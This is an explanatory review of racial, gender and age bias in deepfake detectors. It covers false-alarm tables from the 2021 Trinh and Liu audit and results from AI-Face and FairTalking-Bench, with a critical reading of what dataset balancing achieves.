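### The 2021 audit

Trinh and Liu trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, three of them with extra "blended images", which paste part of one real face onto another. For testing, they took real photographs from two collections with race labels and made fakes by blending faces of the same gender and race. They set each cut-off on FaceForensics++ validation data. These are the shares of real photographs that three of the detectors called fake:

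| Group | Xception | Xception with blended images | Face X-Ray with blended images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 27.6% | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| White women | 27.2% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| African men | 38.2% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| African women | 40.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| Asian men | 30.4% | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Asian women | 28.7% | 22.4% | 18.9% |
| Indian men | 32.1% | 7.4% | 16.3% |
| Indian women | 31.0% | 13.5% | 16.3% |

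Blended images made Xception far more accurate overall, but it then flagged real Asian women more than three times as often as white men.

The study's most quoted number, a 10.7-point difference in error rate between groups, is much less reliable. It compares African women, at 20.6%, with white women, who had the highest error rate at 31.3%, for Xception without blended images. The paper's precision figures imply about 11 fakes per real photograph among the African women and 2.5 among the white women. This detector was better at recognising fakes of African women than real photographs of them, so the large share of fakes lowered its error rate for them. With equal numbers of real and fake images in each group, both error rates would be about 30%. The false-alarm rates in the table don't have this problem.

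Trinh and Liu suspected that the way the training fakes pair people was a source of bias. They call a swap "irregular" if it puts a face onto someone of a different gender or race. By their count, 428 of 720 fakes in FaceForensics++ were irregular, as were 65% of the blended images. Rössler and colleagues say they paired people of the same gender, and the data are mostly consistent with this. White women make up 62% of the women in FaceForensics++, and about 60% of white women's faces and 61% of Asian women's faces went onto white women, as expected if people were paired by gender without regard to race. Most irregular swaps therefore cross race. Two of the four programs transfer only an expression, so half of the fakes contain no facial features from the other person.

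Trinh and Liu argue that if training fakes usually show Asian features on a white woman's head, a network may come to associate Asian features with forgery. But their own results fit this poorly. Only 7% of Asian women's faces in FaceForensics++ were placed on other Asian women, against 21% in the blended images, so FaceForensics++ should have caused the stronger bias. Yet Xception trained on FaceForensics++ alone flagged Asian and white women at nearly the same rate. The blended images number in the millions, which may explain why their effect shows up more. Trinh and Liu say they can't pinpoint the source of the bias.

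Nadimpalli and Rattani (2022), in *GBDF*, labelled several datasets by gender and found that most detectors did better on men. They built a gender-balanced dataset in response.

### What a million labelled faces added

In AI-Face, the 12 detectors flagged real photographs of women as fake more often than those of men, although the dataset has roughly as many women as men. They also flagged people with light skin more often, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the shortage of the three lightest tones. That explanation is plausible, but if many of these pictures are overexposed, the detectors may be reacting to the exposure.

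Adding training data generally made the detectors more accurate but did not reliably make them fairer. Two detectors, F3Net and UCF, became less fair when trained on the full training set. Raising the share of real images while keeping the training set the same size made most detectors fairer.

Good results on one dataset did not always carry over to another. UnivFD, which is built on CLIP, had some of the smallest gaps on AI-Face, where its accuracy differed by 1.6 points between men and women. On Casual Conversations v2 the difference was 7.6 points, the largest of the 12.

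### Equal numbers in 48 groups

Wu and colleagues chose the real videos in FairTalking-Bench, and the portraits for its fakes, so that the four races have equal shares, as do the two genders and the six age bands, which run from 0–9 to 50 and over. Each of the 48 combinations has about 62 real videos. The labels are judgements by people other than the subjects. Eight trained annotators corrected FairFace's predictions, and an expert checked 30 of every 100 and sent the batch back if more than three were wrong.

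Wu and colleagues compared detection accuracy by race for each of the eight generators. Accuracy was lowest for Black faces and highest for white faces with nearly every generator. Because each comparison used a single generator, these gaps can't be explained by the groups' fakes coming from different generators.

For one detector, FTCN, they also measured how many fakes it caught at a cut-off shared by all groups. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 91.5% of the fakes of Black people and 86.8% of those of white people, which reverses the order, though the margins of error overlap. If other detectors behave similarly, the low accuracy for Black faces comes from real videos wrongly called fake. All eight comparisons probably used the same real videos, which would explain why the ranking barely changed.

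*TalkingHeadBench* (2025), an earlier collection of the same kind of fakes, also found its lowest accuracy for Black people, at 81.6% against 87.6% for white people. The exact figure, 81.58%, is 31 out of 38, so the group may have been that small, in which case the margin of error would be larger than the six-point gap.

### Telling three causes apart

A shortage of real examples from one group should mainly raise that group's false alarms. To test this, a researcher would vary the people in the real images and keep the fakes the same. Wu and colleagues came close by training on balanced and unbalanced sets of the same size, but they changed the people in the fakes too. The result for women in AI-Face shows that a shortage can't be the whole explanation, because women were not scarce in that dataset.

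If generators draw one group's faces poorly, detectors should catch more of that group's fakes at a shared cut-off, as FTCN did for Black people. Wu and colleagues also tested whether group differences varied from one generator to another. They found no sign of this for race or gender, but they did for age. The test would miss a weakness shared by all eight generators, perhaps from similar training data. Having people rate each group's fakes separately would be a more direct test. The team checked the brightness and contrast of real videos and found no significant racial differences within any source, but that doesn't measure the quality of the fakes.

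Swaps across groups can't explain the gaps among detectors trained on FairTalking-Bench, because each of its fakes animates a single portrait. They may still contribute to the gaps in FaceForensics++ and other swap datasets. Testing this would require two training sets made from the same people, one with swaps only within groups and one with swaps across them. Trinh and Liu kept their test fakes within groups, which gave them clean labels, but they did not retrain any detector this way.

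Avoiding cross-group swaps has a cost in an unbalanced pool. As Rowan and Pears' formula shows, it leaves small groups with hardly any fakes.

### How much balancing helps

Wu and colleagues' main comparison uses 2,371 real and 2,372 fake training videos in each condition. A smaller one uses 1,104 of each, and its unbalanced set is 65% male, 40% white and 11% Black. All the detectors faced the same balanced test set. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between any two groups defined by race and gender in the share of real videos, or of fakes, that a detector classified correctly:

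| Detector | Main, unbalanced | Main, balanced | Smaller, unbalanced | Smaller, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 29.2 | 22.2 | 39.2 | 25.1 |
| FTCN | 49.5 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 13.6 |
| TALL | 22.2 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 |
| Forensics Adapter | 5.7 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 19.4 |

Balancing reduced the gap in all eight comparisons but never eliminated it. The average reduction was about a third in the main experiment and two-fifths in the smaller one.

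The individual figures are imprecise because the test set has only about 36 real videos per group, so one video changes a group's result by nearly three points. Forensics Adapter's gap of 5.6 points amounts to two videos. In the main experiment, the 95% intervals for balanced and unbalanced training overlap for every detector. The agreement across eight comparisons is better evidence than any single comparison.

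Wu and colleagues also stress that balancing helps at very strict cut-offs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Forensics Adapter caught 97.8% of fakes after balanced training and 79.9% after unbalanced training. But the test set has only about 290 real videos, and 0.1% of that is less than a third of one video, so the cut-off depends on the one or two real videos that scored highest.

Another option is to train detectors explicitly to treat groups alike. On AI-Face, the largest gap between age groups was 14.8 points for PG-FDD, which is trained this way, and 27.9 for Xception. PG-FDD also had the highest AUC of the 12 detectors, at 0.992.

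Such gains are hard to check on other datasets when whole groups are missing. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2026) trains on FaceForensics++ and tests on other datasets, but has no separate Asian group for DFD, whose footage shows only 28 people. *FairReL* (2026) also leaves blanks for groups with no labelled members in a test set.

Detectors may also become less fair as they are updated. *Time to Fake It* (2026) sorts AI-Face's images into 11 steps by the date each source dataset appeared, trains detectors on one step after another, and reports that these updates make unfairness worse.
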